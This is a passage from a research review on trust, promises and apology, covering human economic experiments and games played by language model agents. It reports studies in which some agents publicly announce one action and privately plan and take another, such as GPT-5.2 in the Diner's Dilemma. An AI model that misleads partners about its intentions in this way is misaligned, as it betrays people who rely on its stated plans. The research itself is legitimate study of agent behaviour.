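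The wording of a promise also affects behavior. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) allowed B to send only a bare promise or nothing, and players behaved much as they did when they could not communicate. A model that represents a promise only by its content, as a trust graph does, would not capture this effect.

### Telling people what others expect

Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that the choices might have caused the guesses. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that A expects it. Psychologists call this tendency to think others are like oneself the false consensus effect.

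In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues removed this possibility by telling the second player what the first one expected. To keep first players from exaggerating, they paid them for accurate guesses and did not reveal that anyone else would see the guesses. They ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In one, a player divided a sum of money with a stranger. Another was a trust game in which the experimenters multiplied the first player's money by five, and the last was a close copy of Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages.

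| Game | Pairs analysed | What first players expected | What second players did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 84 | To receive 32% | Gave 24% | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | To get back 41% | Returned 43% | 0.085 |
| Die game | 44 | 43% would roll | 61% rolled | −0.071 |

None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. In the die game, the Bs who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses than those who did not, 42 against 46 per cent. This comes close to testing guilt about expectations against Lorini's guilt about one's own standards. Many players were generous, but their generosity did not follow the other player's expectations, which fits guilt about standards better.

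Defenders of guilt aversion can reply that the experiments may have missed a small effect. With 44 pairs, the die game alone cannot rule out a correlation of about 0.2. They can also reply that people may disregard greedy expectations, as in the version of the theory with a "legitimate limit". But when Ellingsen and colleagues dropped the six recipients who expected more than half of the money, the correlation was still almost exactly zero. A third reply is that guilt-averse people and people who repay kindness respond to expectations in opposite ways, so their responses could cancel out. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, tested this in a trust game and found little evidence for it.

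The more important reply concerns promises, because the players in these three experiments had made none. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) used the same die game with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students exchanged messages before learning which of them would decide whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner and let them read the messages this partner had received from someone else. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so a promise raised their expectations equally either way.

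Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner. When they were given a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, they rolled 54 per cent of the time, although their estimates of what the partner expected were about the same. When the new partner had received no promise, their estimates were clearly lower, but they still rolled 52 per cent of the time. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word, whatever others expect.

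Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied the expectations instead, and found that people who had made a promise changed their behaviour when they had reason to think the other person expected more. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, point out that neither experiment varies both promises and expectations, so they cannot show how much each contributes. Still, the results are compatible if people feel guilty mainly about disappointing expectations they created themselves. A modeller could represent this by making a player's sensitivity to guilt depend on whether it has made a promise to this partner. The seller's promise should then make the next delivery more likely, but it might have much less effect if a different manager took over the account.

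The evidence about stakes also fits poorly with guilt aversion. The argument about why the buyer paid implies that a player who gives up more by trusting must expect more in return, so a guilt-averse partner should be more likely to reward that trust. Yet in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, raising the value of staying out from $5 to $7 reduced the share of Bs who rolled, both with and without messages. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, found a similar drop in a modified trust game with 128 participants. When the first player's initial allocation doubled, sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent and trusting from 34.4 to 14.1 per cent. Stringhi attributes this mainly to the second players' dislike of ending up with less than the first. However, Ellingsen and colleagues cite an experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith in which people rewarded trust more often when the first player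 had given up an attractive alternative.

### Responding to a partner's expression

A player's visible emotions can also affect whether the other player cooperates. In 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch published an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against two computer agents with animated faces. Both agents played tit-for-tat, but their expressions suggested different goals. The cooperative agent showed joy after mutual cooperation, for example, and remorse after exploiting the participant. The other agent's expressions suited a player interested only in its own score. Participants cooperated significantly more with the cooperative agent.

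In 2014 the three researchers and Stephen Read published five further experiments on how people interpret such expressions. People responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than to the same smile from a cooperative one. Written statements of the partner's appraisal, such as whether the outcome suited its goals and who was to blame for it, had the same effect as the faces. The researchers concluded that people infer the partner's appraisal from its expression, and its intentions from the appraisal. For example, a partner that looks angry after a defection appears to blame the participant, which implies that it had wanted cooperation.

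This is good evidence for the appraisal theories behind the logics of emotion, at least as an account of how people interpret one another. Under Adam and colleagues' definition of joy, anyone who sees an agent show joy at an outcome can infer that the agent wanted it. But the inference is only as reliable as the display. An agent with an animated face loses nothing by showing remorse after every defection, and people who learned this would presumably stop responding to it.

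### From people to artificial agents

Some of these findings apply directly to programs that deal with people. De Melo and colleagues' participants were responding to a computer agent, and a program helped the victims in Vasalou and colleagues' study recover their trust. Human suppliers should therefore react to a purchasing agent's apology roughly as the participants did, at least if they are similar to those participants.

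Findings about motives do not carry over in the same way. A student who rolls the die gives up $4 to keep a promise, but a program has no use for $4 unless its designer has given it goals that money serves. The designer also chooses its sensitivity to guilt, which may be zero. The case is less obvious for language model agents, which learn from human writing and might reproduce human patterns of promising, apologising and retaliating without the motives behind them. They might also reproduce what people say about such situations rather than what people do, and the imagined apologies suggest that these can differ.

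The experimental designs transfer to artificial agents more easily than the results do. Vanberg's switch of partners works just as well with programs. An experimenter can also restore a program to its original state and rerun it with only the promise changed, which is impossible with a human participant.

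## Experiments with language model agents: gaining and losing trust

A language model agent is a large language model that chooses actions, which in these experiments are mostly moves in a game with other agents. *Trust Between AI Agents*, by Yujiao Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures trust by comparing an agent that knows a partner's record with an identical agent that does not. Like the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues, the measure is based on the idea that an agent that trusts a partner checks it less.

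### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A, B, C and D, play a series of escape-room games. To escape they need a four-part password, and each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one of the parts. An agent cannot see the others' puzzles or answers. It sees only which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In each round it can

- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it
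- volunteer a complete password.

If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes and keeps its remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

A, B and C are copies of the model that Chen is testing. D follows a script that determines in which games it gets its puzzle wrong. The others don't learn directly when D is wrong, but they may solve D's puzzle and get a different answer, or they may suspect an error when a volunteer dies.

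Some models check strangers far more than others, so a count of checks would partly measure caution. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally during a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. If D has always been right and the model checks less than its memoryless version, Chen counts the difference as trust.

Each of six models completed five runs with a reliable D, ten runs of 11 games for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 games without memory. These samples are small, and Chen treats differences between models as descriptive only.

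### How far checking fell

The table shows the average number of checks per game, apparently by all three copies together.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

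With a reliable D, the first four models checked about 60 to 85 per cent less than their memoryless versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about as much as its own. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because the paper reports its drop as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

Chen writes that a single early failure largely prevents this reduction in checking. That is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, but Opus and GPT-5.1 kept most of the reduction, and Sonnet checked as little as it did when D never failed. Failures after a good record had a clearer effect. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 a game and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9.

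Most of the reduction in checks when D is reliable has little to do with D. The models usually check the first two puzzles first, and D always has the fourth. Without memory, only 3 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks were of D, or fewer than one check of D every ten games. With memory, it made about two fewer checks a game, and nearly all the checks it dropped were on copies of itself. For Opus, roughly 30 per cent of the reduction concerned D. The total therefore shows how far a model came to trust the team, or the routine the team had settled into. The share of checks aimed at D is a better measure of trust in D.

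### Who comes under suspicion

After one failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 7 per cent without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The shares for Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, as expected if they checked all four puzzles equally. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro become wary of the teammate that failed, while the two Claude models become wary of the whole team. A buyer of the first kind would respond to an unreliable seller by inspecting that seller's parts more often, while a buyer of the second kind would start inspecting every seller's parts.

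But this difference may depend on how often D fails. When D was wrong in the first two games, Opus aimed 53 per cent of its checks at D and Sonnet 57 per cent. The Claude models can evidently identify the source of errors, but they seem to need more evidence before they concentrate their checks on it.

Both models aimed a smaller share of their checks at D when its two failures were spread apart than when they were adjacent. With failures in games 1 and 5, the share was 37 per cent for Opus and 24 per cent for Sonnet, although the last failure was more recent than in the adjacent pattern. The total number of checks was almost the same for both patterns, so adjacent failures shifted checks towards D rather than adding to them.

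Simple counting explains little of this. Suppose an agent knows about every failure and estimates the chance of another as (failures + 1)/(games + 2). After two failures in two games, its estimate is 75 per cent. Averaged over the nine games in which D is right, the estimate is 42 per cent when the failures are adjacent and 39 per cent when they are spread out. The difference is in the right direction but much too small. Chen suggests that the models carry their experience forward as a short story, which becomes "D is unreliable" after two failures in a row but rarely after two scattered ones.

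The experiment does not test this explanation, and another is possible. After a first failure the agents may watch D more closely, so they can more easily catch a second one straight away. By game 5 they may have relaxed, and if a volunteer then dies, they may not know whose answer was wrong.

A good record before D failed led some models to check it less afterwards and others to check it more. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D if it had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55 per cent if it had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead checked D more after the later failures, at 92 per cent against 82 for GPT-5.1 and 43 per cent against 21 for Gemini. These two models found it harder to trust a partner again when it failed after a good start than when it started badly.

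### Trust and survival

Across all failure patterns, 84 per cent of GPT-5.1 agents survived, about the same as for Opus and Sonnet. About 74 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents survived, and 44 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Of its deaths, 99 per cent happened because nobody had volunteered and 1 per cent because of a wrong password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy.

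That is reasonable where delay is harmful, but the link between trust and survival is partly built into the game. A team that volunteers in the first round has little time to check anything, so quick decisions reduce the number of checks whether or not they come from trust. The rules also penalize waiting. If waiting were safe and a wrong password killed the whole team, heavy checking might have been the best policy. Low checking can also be beneficial without any growth of trust. When D was reliable, GPT-5.4-mini kept more coins than either Claude model because it had never checked much.

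### What less checking can reveal

Chen considers several simpler explanations. If the models had only learned that checking uses a lot of resources, they would have checked less whatever D's record was. If they had become better at the puzzles, they would have had no reason to single out D, since the puzzles were equally easy in every condition. The comparison with memoryless agents controls for differences in natural caution. A sceptic could also say that the agents are only following their running summary of earlier games. Chen replies that trust based on experience consists of recording a partner's performance and acting on it. Chen accepts that the agents may partly be just updating probabilities, but argues that this would still be trust in the behavioural sense.

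These replies work well for the suspicion that follows failures, but less well for the large reductions in checking when D is reliable. An agent that had learned "we always escape when we don't bother checking" would behave the same way without having any opinion about D.

Herzig and colleagues' logical definition of trust has four conditions, which this measure can detect only in combination. The rules are supposed to supply the goal of escaping with as many coins as possible. An agent that chooses not to check D's answer presumably expects it to be right, which requires D to be able to solve the puzzle, to intend to solve it honestly, and to send an answer that fits the password. When D fails, the agent becomes less confident in D's answers and checks more, but the extra checks look the same whether it thinks D is bad at arithmetic or is sabotaging the team. Castelfranchi and Falcone argued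 that these two doubts call for different precautions.

Small changes to the game could separate these conditions. The experimenter could tell the agents that D's puzzle had arrived garbled, which is a matter of circumstances, or that D earns a bonus if the others die, which gives them a reason to doubt its intentions. Replacing D with a calculator that has the same record would test whether the agents trust D or only rely on it. If they checked the calculator as rarely as they checked D, the experiment would be measuring only the kind of reliance people place on an alarm clock.

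### Responding to evidence and responding well

Agents can adjust their checking in the right direction and still check too much. Chen does not calculate how much checking would have been best, but *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does this for 324 short scenarios. In each one, a model makes three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over. The instructions include the costs and probabilities, so the model's choices can always be compared with the best ones.

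Some of the seven models were newer than Chen's. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 per cent of scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 62 per cent. A common mistake was unnecessary testing. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to test at first, Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they had been free, because they could not have improved any later decision.

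Chu and Huang also changed a partner's record while keeping everything else the same. In one case, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both models responded to the evidence but started out too cautious. A measure based only on change, like Chen's, would miss this excess caution.

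The models' difficulty is probably not in recognising who is reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four partners more than 90 per cent of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models managed only 40 to 53 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Asking a model about trust

Checking cannot distinguish competence from willingness, but a language model can discuss the two separately. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could apply Castelfranchi and Falcone's concepts to a conversation. Emiliano Lorini, one of the researchers, had also helped translate those concepts into logic.

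The models read five conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student, Alex. After each one, they assessed the pair's goals, willingness, competence, sense of security and trust in each other. In the fourth conversation, Alex has missed a second deadline without asking for help. The professor doubts that Alex can work independently but gives him a simpler task. GPT-4o recognised that the professor now trusted Alex less, that Alex's competence was in question and that Alex was still willing to try.

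Debnath and colleagues scored the models' answers from 0 to 3 by how well they matched the first author's own answers. GPT-4o did best overall. On the fourth conversation, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 scored only 1 for willingness, and Mixtral scored 1 for the level of trust. GPT-4o's output included the false detail that the professor had asked for a clear method.

This is weak evidence that the models can reason with the theory. The instructions defined trust and listed willingness, competence and safety, so a model could produce a sensible answer by matching a sentence from the conversation to each one. Only one person, an author of the study, supplied the correct answers. The conversations also state most of what the models had to infer. For example, the professor tells Alex that trust depends on results and that he sees a pattern of delays. A harder test would describe two failures with the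 same result, one due to inability and the other to unwillingness, and check whether the model chose different precautions for each.

All four models are also old by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model acts on its assessment.

### Trust scores and lies

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both what agents said about trust and what they did. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action, which did not have to match the announcement. Afterwards it scored its trust in each of the others from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"), and saw these scores again when planning the next round.

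In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each can order a cheap dish or an expensive one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The table shows the results when all five agents were copies of the same model.

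| Model | Usually announced | Usually ordered | Average payoff | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Expensive | Expensive | 2.00 | 2.6 |

The Llama agents trusted one another least, even though they cooperated in nearly every round. Trust was highest among the Claude agents, which almost never cooperated. In the first round, the Claude agents all announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and gave one another the lowest possible trust score. After that they were mostly honest about ordering the expensive dish, and their scores rose to about 2.9.

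This is less strange than it looks, because the scale measures whether an agent does what it announces. That is trust in a source of information, as in the belief revision systems, rather than trust that another agent will do what one wants. A buyer could give the highest score to a seller that always admits it will not deliver, and still be right not to order from it.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed Claude and GPT agents. Payoffs stayed at 2 while trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, according to the main text. The paper's detailed averages show smaller rises. When a single GPT agent announced first, four Claude agents raised their average score for it from 2.8 to 4.1 between the early and late rounds. With the roles reversed, the Claude agent's score for the four GPT agents rose only from 1.3 to 2.2.

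The trust scores also cast doubt on one of the paper's explanations. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. But these payoffs imply that the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Since the Claude agents misled the others in only 14 per cent of cases, they must usually have announced the expensive dish. So Llama mostly lost money to partners that had announced their orders truthfully. A habit of ordering the cheap dish, which Llama also showed when playing with copies of itself, fits this better than misplaced trust does.

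The private plans record what each agent said it intended, and Chen's game has no such record. In the games where agents most often broke their word, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the plan. In other cases, an agent announced its plan honestly and then changed its mind. GPT-5.2 mostly did this in a game where one player has to volunteer for the good of the rest. In logical terms, an agent that plans a lie never intends to do what it announces, while an agent that changes its mind drops an intention it had. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produces the model's choice.

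### Cooperation without trust

If agents can cooperate while giving one another the lowest trust scores, a high rate of cooperation does not show that they trust one another. Trust based on experience should make an agent's behaviour depend on what its partners have done. Two studies from 2026 looked beyond the overall rate of cooperation for this dependence.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network, choosing the same move for all of them in each round. Of nine models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 came closest to the human rate of cooperation. Like people, its agents cooperated less after the early rounds and then settled at a steady level.

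The individual agents were less like people. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also responded differently to their neighbours. After an agent had defected, having more cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect to the one it had in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made some of the results more human, but did not correct these responses.

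A group's cooperation rate can also change for reasons unrelated to experience. In *NetworkGames* (2025), changing the prompted personalities of the best-connected agents raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent, although these agents made up less than a tenth of the total.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. The group does best to pay exactly 120 when that probability is above one half, and nothing when it is below.

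Five models played 3,950 games. Four of them paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero when playing with copies of themselves. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, which could not benefit anyone. A program that paid 2 units every round without reading anything would have looked about as cooperative as these agents.

Scripted partners gave a better test, and four models did respond to them. The type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what the models contributed, and the level of risk explained almost none. But the models responded slowly or unhelpfully. With five partners that never contributed, the target was out of reach after six or seven rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 14 units before that point and almost nothing afterwards, while Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 units before it and another 12 afterwards. A buyer that behaved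 like Gemini would keep paying a seller that never delivered until the seller went out of business, and a buyer that behaved like Qwen would continue paying after that.

Fixed habits can fail when the partners change. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with a Qwen agent, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had watched their partner contribute its share for nine rounds, so an agent that based its trust on experience would also have expected it to contribute in the last. In the next game, however, that agent should expect the shortfall and prepare for it. Huynh and colleagues' agents, unlike Chen's, did not carry memories from one game to the next.

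Their prompts also raise a doubt about the goal condition, because the basic instructions never told the players what to aim for. When new instructions stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its zero-risk payments from 18 units to almost nothing. A model may therefore not adopt a game's payoffs as its own goals unless the prompt tells it to, and an experimenter who assumes it has can mistake its default behavior for trust.

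### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The closest thing to field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and has a reputation system based on "karma". According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its members also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that the agents quickly produced what looked like governments, religions and mutual aid. But only 4.1 per cent of their interactions were reciprocal, and conversations never went more than four replies deep. Such short exchanges give agents little chance to develop trust based on a partner's record.

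*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines how agents on the Moltbook platform respond when others post risky instructions, and notes that studies of real agent societies are rare. Causes are also hard to identify on Moltbook because, as *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out, it has no experimental controls and people can influence what the agents post. None of these studies measures whether an agent came to rely on another because of how the other had behaved, and there seems to be no such measurement for agents that trade, write software or divide up work.

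The findings about trust between language model agents come from games, mostly short ones with scripted partners or copies of the same model. The models tested are older than the leading ones of December 2026. Chen limits the conclusions to the six versions tested, which is sensible given the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen's test needs only ordinary access to a model and modest computing power, so developers could repeat it on each new release.

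## Experiments with language model agents: apology, memory and the return to cooperation

The unreliable partner in Chen's escape rooms never apologised or made amends, so only a run of correct answers could restore trust in it. Other researchers have studied what language model agents do immediately after a defection, and whether an apology, a payment or a shorter memory brings them back to cooperation.

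The early results were discouraging. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with one another and with simple programs. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. It resumed cooperation no more readily when the researchers changed the cover story or made the game longer. When they told it in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds.

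GPT-4 may have defected because that scored the most points, rather than because it held a grudge. The program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 had been told when the game would end. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, and would have earned 72 by cooperating throughout. It started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but a mistake is a reason to excuse a defection rather than to forgive it. Later models seem more flexible. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played against 240 classical strategies, did at least as well as the best of them, and adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

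### Who apologised

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a prisoner's dilemma with penalties. In the standard version, each agent loses 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

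Each model played a copy of itself. The experimenters told both copies how the last round had gone, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy then decided whether to apologise. If it did, it wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages, both copies chose their next move, and the trial ended. In 7,680 of the 8,640 trials, the experimenters also described an earlier round and specified who had apologised after it.

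GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent. When it had no information about an earlier round, it apologised in 17 of 30 trials after exploiting its partner and in 6 of 30 after its partner exploited it. Mistral apologised in all 60 of these trials. When it had that information, it apologised more often as the victim than as the exploiter, by 11 percentage points.

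A victim who apologises is not admitting fault, because the victim did nothing wrong. The instructions may have encouraged such apologies, since they asked each agent, in the same sentence, to decide whether to apologise and to give a reason for apologising. But all four models received the same instructions, and two of them almost never apologised when they were not at fault.

Claude's apologies also depended on earlier ones. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23 per cent if it alone had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98 and 42 per cent. Claude seems to have apologised partly to reciprocate, whereas GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their own defections whatever had happened before.

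### What happened after an apology

The table shows how often the agent that apologised cooperated in the next round, and how often its partner did, in per cent.

| Model | After exploiting its partner: agent | Partner | After mutual defection: agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

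Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologising. When it exploited its partner and did not apologise, it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time. Mistral could be less likely to cooperate after an apology. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 94 per cent of the trials where it did not apologise and in 49 per cent of those where it did. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the most likely to cooperate next, but they apologised so regularly after defecting that their apologies carried almost no information. A buyer would therefore need to know which model was running the seller to learn much from the seller's apology.

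When one tit-for-tat player exploits another, the two swap roles in the next round. Gemini's pairs did this about half the time and GPT-5.5's about a third of the time, despite the apology. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat players would keep defecting, but these two models nearly always went back to cooperating. So they returned to cooperation more readily when both agents had defected than when only one had. Some of the retaliation may have been an attempt to equalize the scores. In one version of the game, agents that take turns exploiting each other each lose an average of 5 points a round, the same as under steady cooperation.

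The agents' stated reasons were no better a guide to the outcome. When Claude gave repairing trust as its reason after exploiting its partner, about 74 per cent of trials ended in mutual cooperation. When Mistral gave the same reason, 23 per cent ended in mutual cooperation and 49 per cent in mutual defection.

Some agents also seem to have lost track of which move was which. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIRGAME, the software framework used in the experiment. The instructions call defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B" to avoid moral language. In one trial, Claude apologised and proposed that both agents "cooperate with OptionA". Both then chose Option A and so defected. An observer who saw only the apology and the next move would conclude that Claude had broken its word, although it did what it had proposed.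 In terms of the logic of trust, Claude may have had a sound intention but a false belief about the effect of the action. It could also have been trying to mislead its partner, and Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

The data also cannot show that an apology has any effect. The agents chose whether to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate. For example, a history in which both agents had apologised could encourage Claude to apologise again and to cooperate. Claude's pattern also appeared in the trials without an earlier round, which rules out that explanation but not others. The experimenters could easily have run a better test by adding or deleting apologies at random, since they wrote a fresh prompt for the second decision that described the situation and any apologies.

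Each model was paired with itself, so after mutual defection the two copies were in the same position. They may both cooperate because they reason alike rather than because either apology persuaded the other. The experimenters also supplied the history, so the agents were apologising for defections they had not chosen. This puts every model in the same situations, but it leaves open how often a model would get into them and whether it would respond in the same way to a defection of its own. Each trial ended after one more move, so these results do not show whether renewed cooperation lasts.

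### What compensation added

In the last 480 trials, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. No agent did this after mutual cooperation or after its partner had exploited it. The table shows what happened when an agent exploited its partner and then compensated it.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average payment | Agent cooperated | Partner cooperated | Both cooperated |
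|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

After mutual defection, only Mistral paid, and 70 per cent of those trials ended in mutual defection again.

In the evolutionary simulations, an apology deters cheats only if it costs more than they gain by defecting. In the language model experiments, an agent that exploits its partner gains by avoiding the penalty for mutual cooperation, which is 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third. The average payments would exceed this gain in the first two versions, so the theory suggests they should often have been credible. Ufeoshi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people judged costlier apologies to be more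 sincere. But a partner that trusted costlier apologies more would often have been wrong about Claude and Mistral. Both agents cooperated in 9 of the 16 trials where Claude only apologised, compared with 3 of the 14 where it also paid.

This does not refute the theory, which is about which strategies spread when success depends on payoffs. Nobody selected these models for their scores in such games, so they could pay and then defect even if that strategy would die out in a population. The simulations also assume that the victim forgives once it receives the payment, but Mistral's partner received the payment in all 30 trials and then cooperated in only one.

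Compensation may have affected the recipient's behaviour more than the payer's. After exploiting its partner and apologising, Gemini always cooperated, whether or not it had paid compensation. Its partner cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's payments averaged 5 points, half of the victim's loss, and in one message it explained that it was sharing the penalty equally. After Mistral's average payment, the victim's penalty was still nearly twice the exploiter's. Perhaps victims respond more to a fair division of the loss than to the cost of the apology. An experimenter could test this by giving the same victim payments of different sizes, since comparing different models cannot establish it.

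### How much of the past an agent sees

A language model agent keeps a record of earlier rounds only if its developer includes one in the prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this record from 0 to 80 rounds. They tested seven models with downloadable weights in four games lasting up to 500 rounds. In each game, two or three copies of one model played together. In the prompt, the researchers told the copies to maximise their long-run payoff and gave the chance of another round as 99 per cent.

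One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it takes a further 2 from the other. Cooperating means claiming 5. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, unlike the one described earlier, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

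Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some examples, with cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
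| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With no history, the agents could not reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round was like a separate game. Their low cooperation fits *CoopEval* (2026), which found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Two rounds of history raised cooperation sharply in most combinations.

As memory increased from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell in 18 combinations, by 3 to 85 percentage points. It stayed at 90 per cent or more in the other ten. Five of those ten were in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell for only two of the seven models. A researcher who had tested only that game might have concluded that longer memory is mostly harmless.

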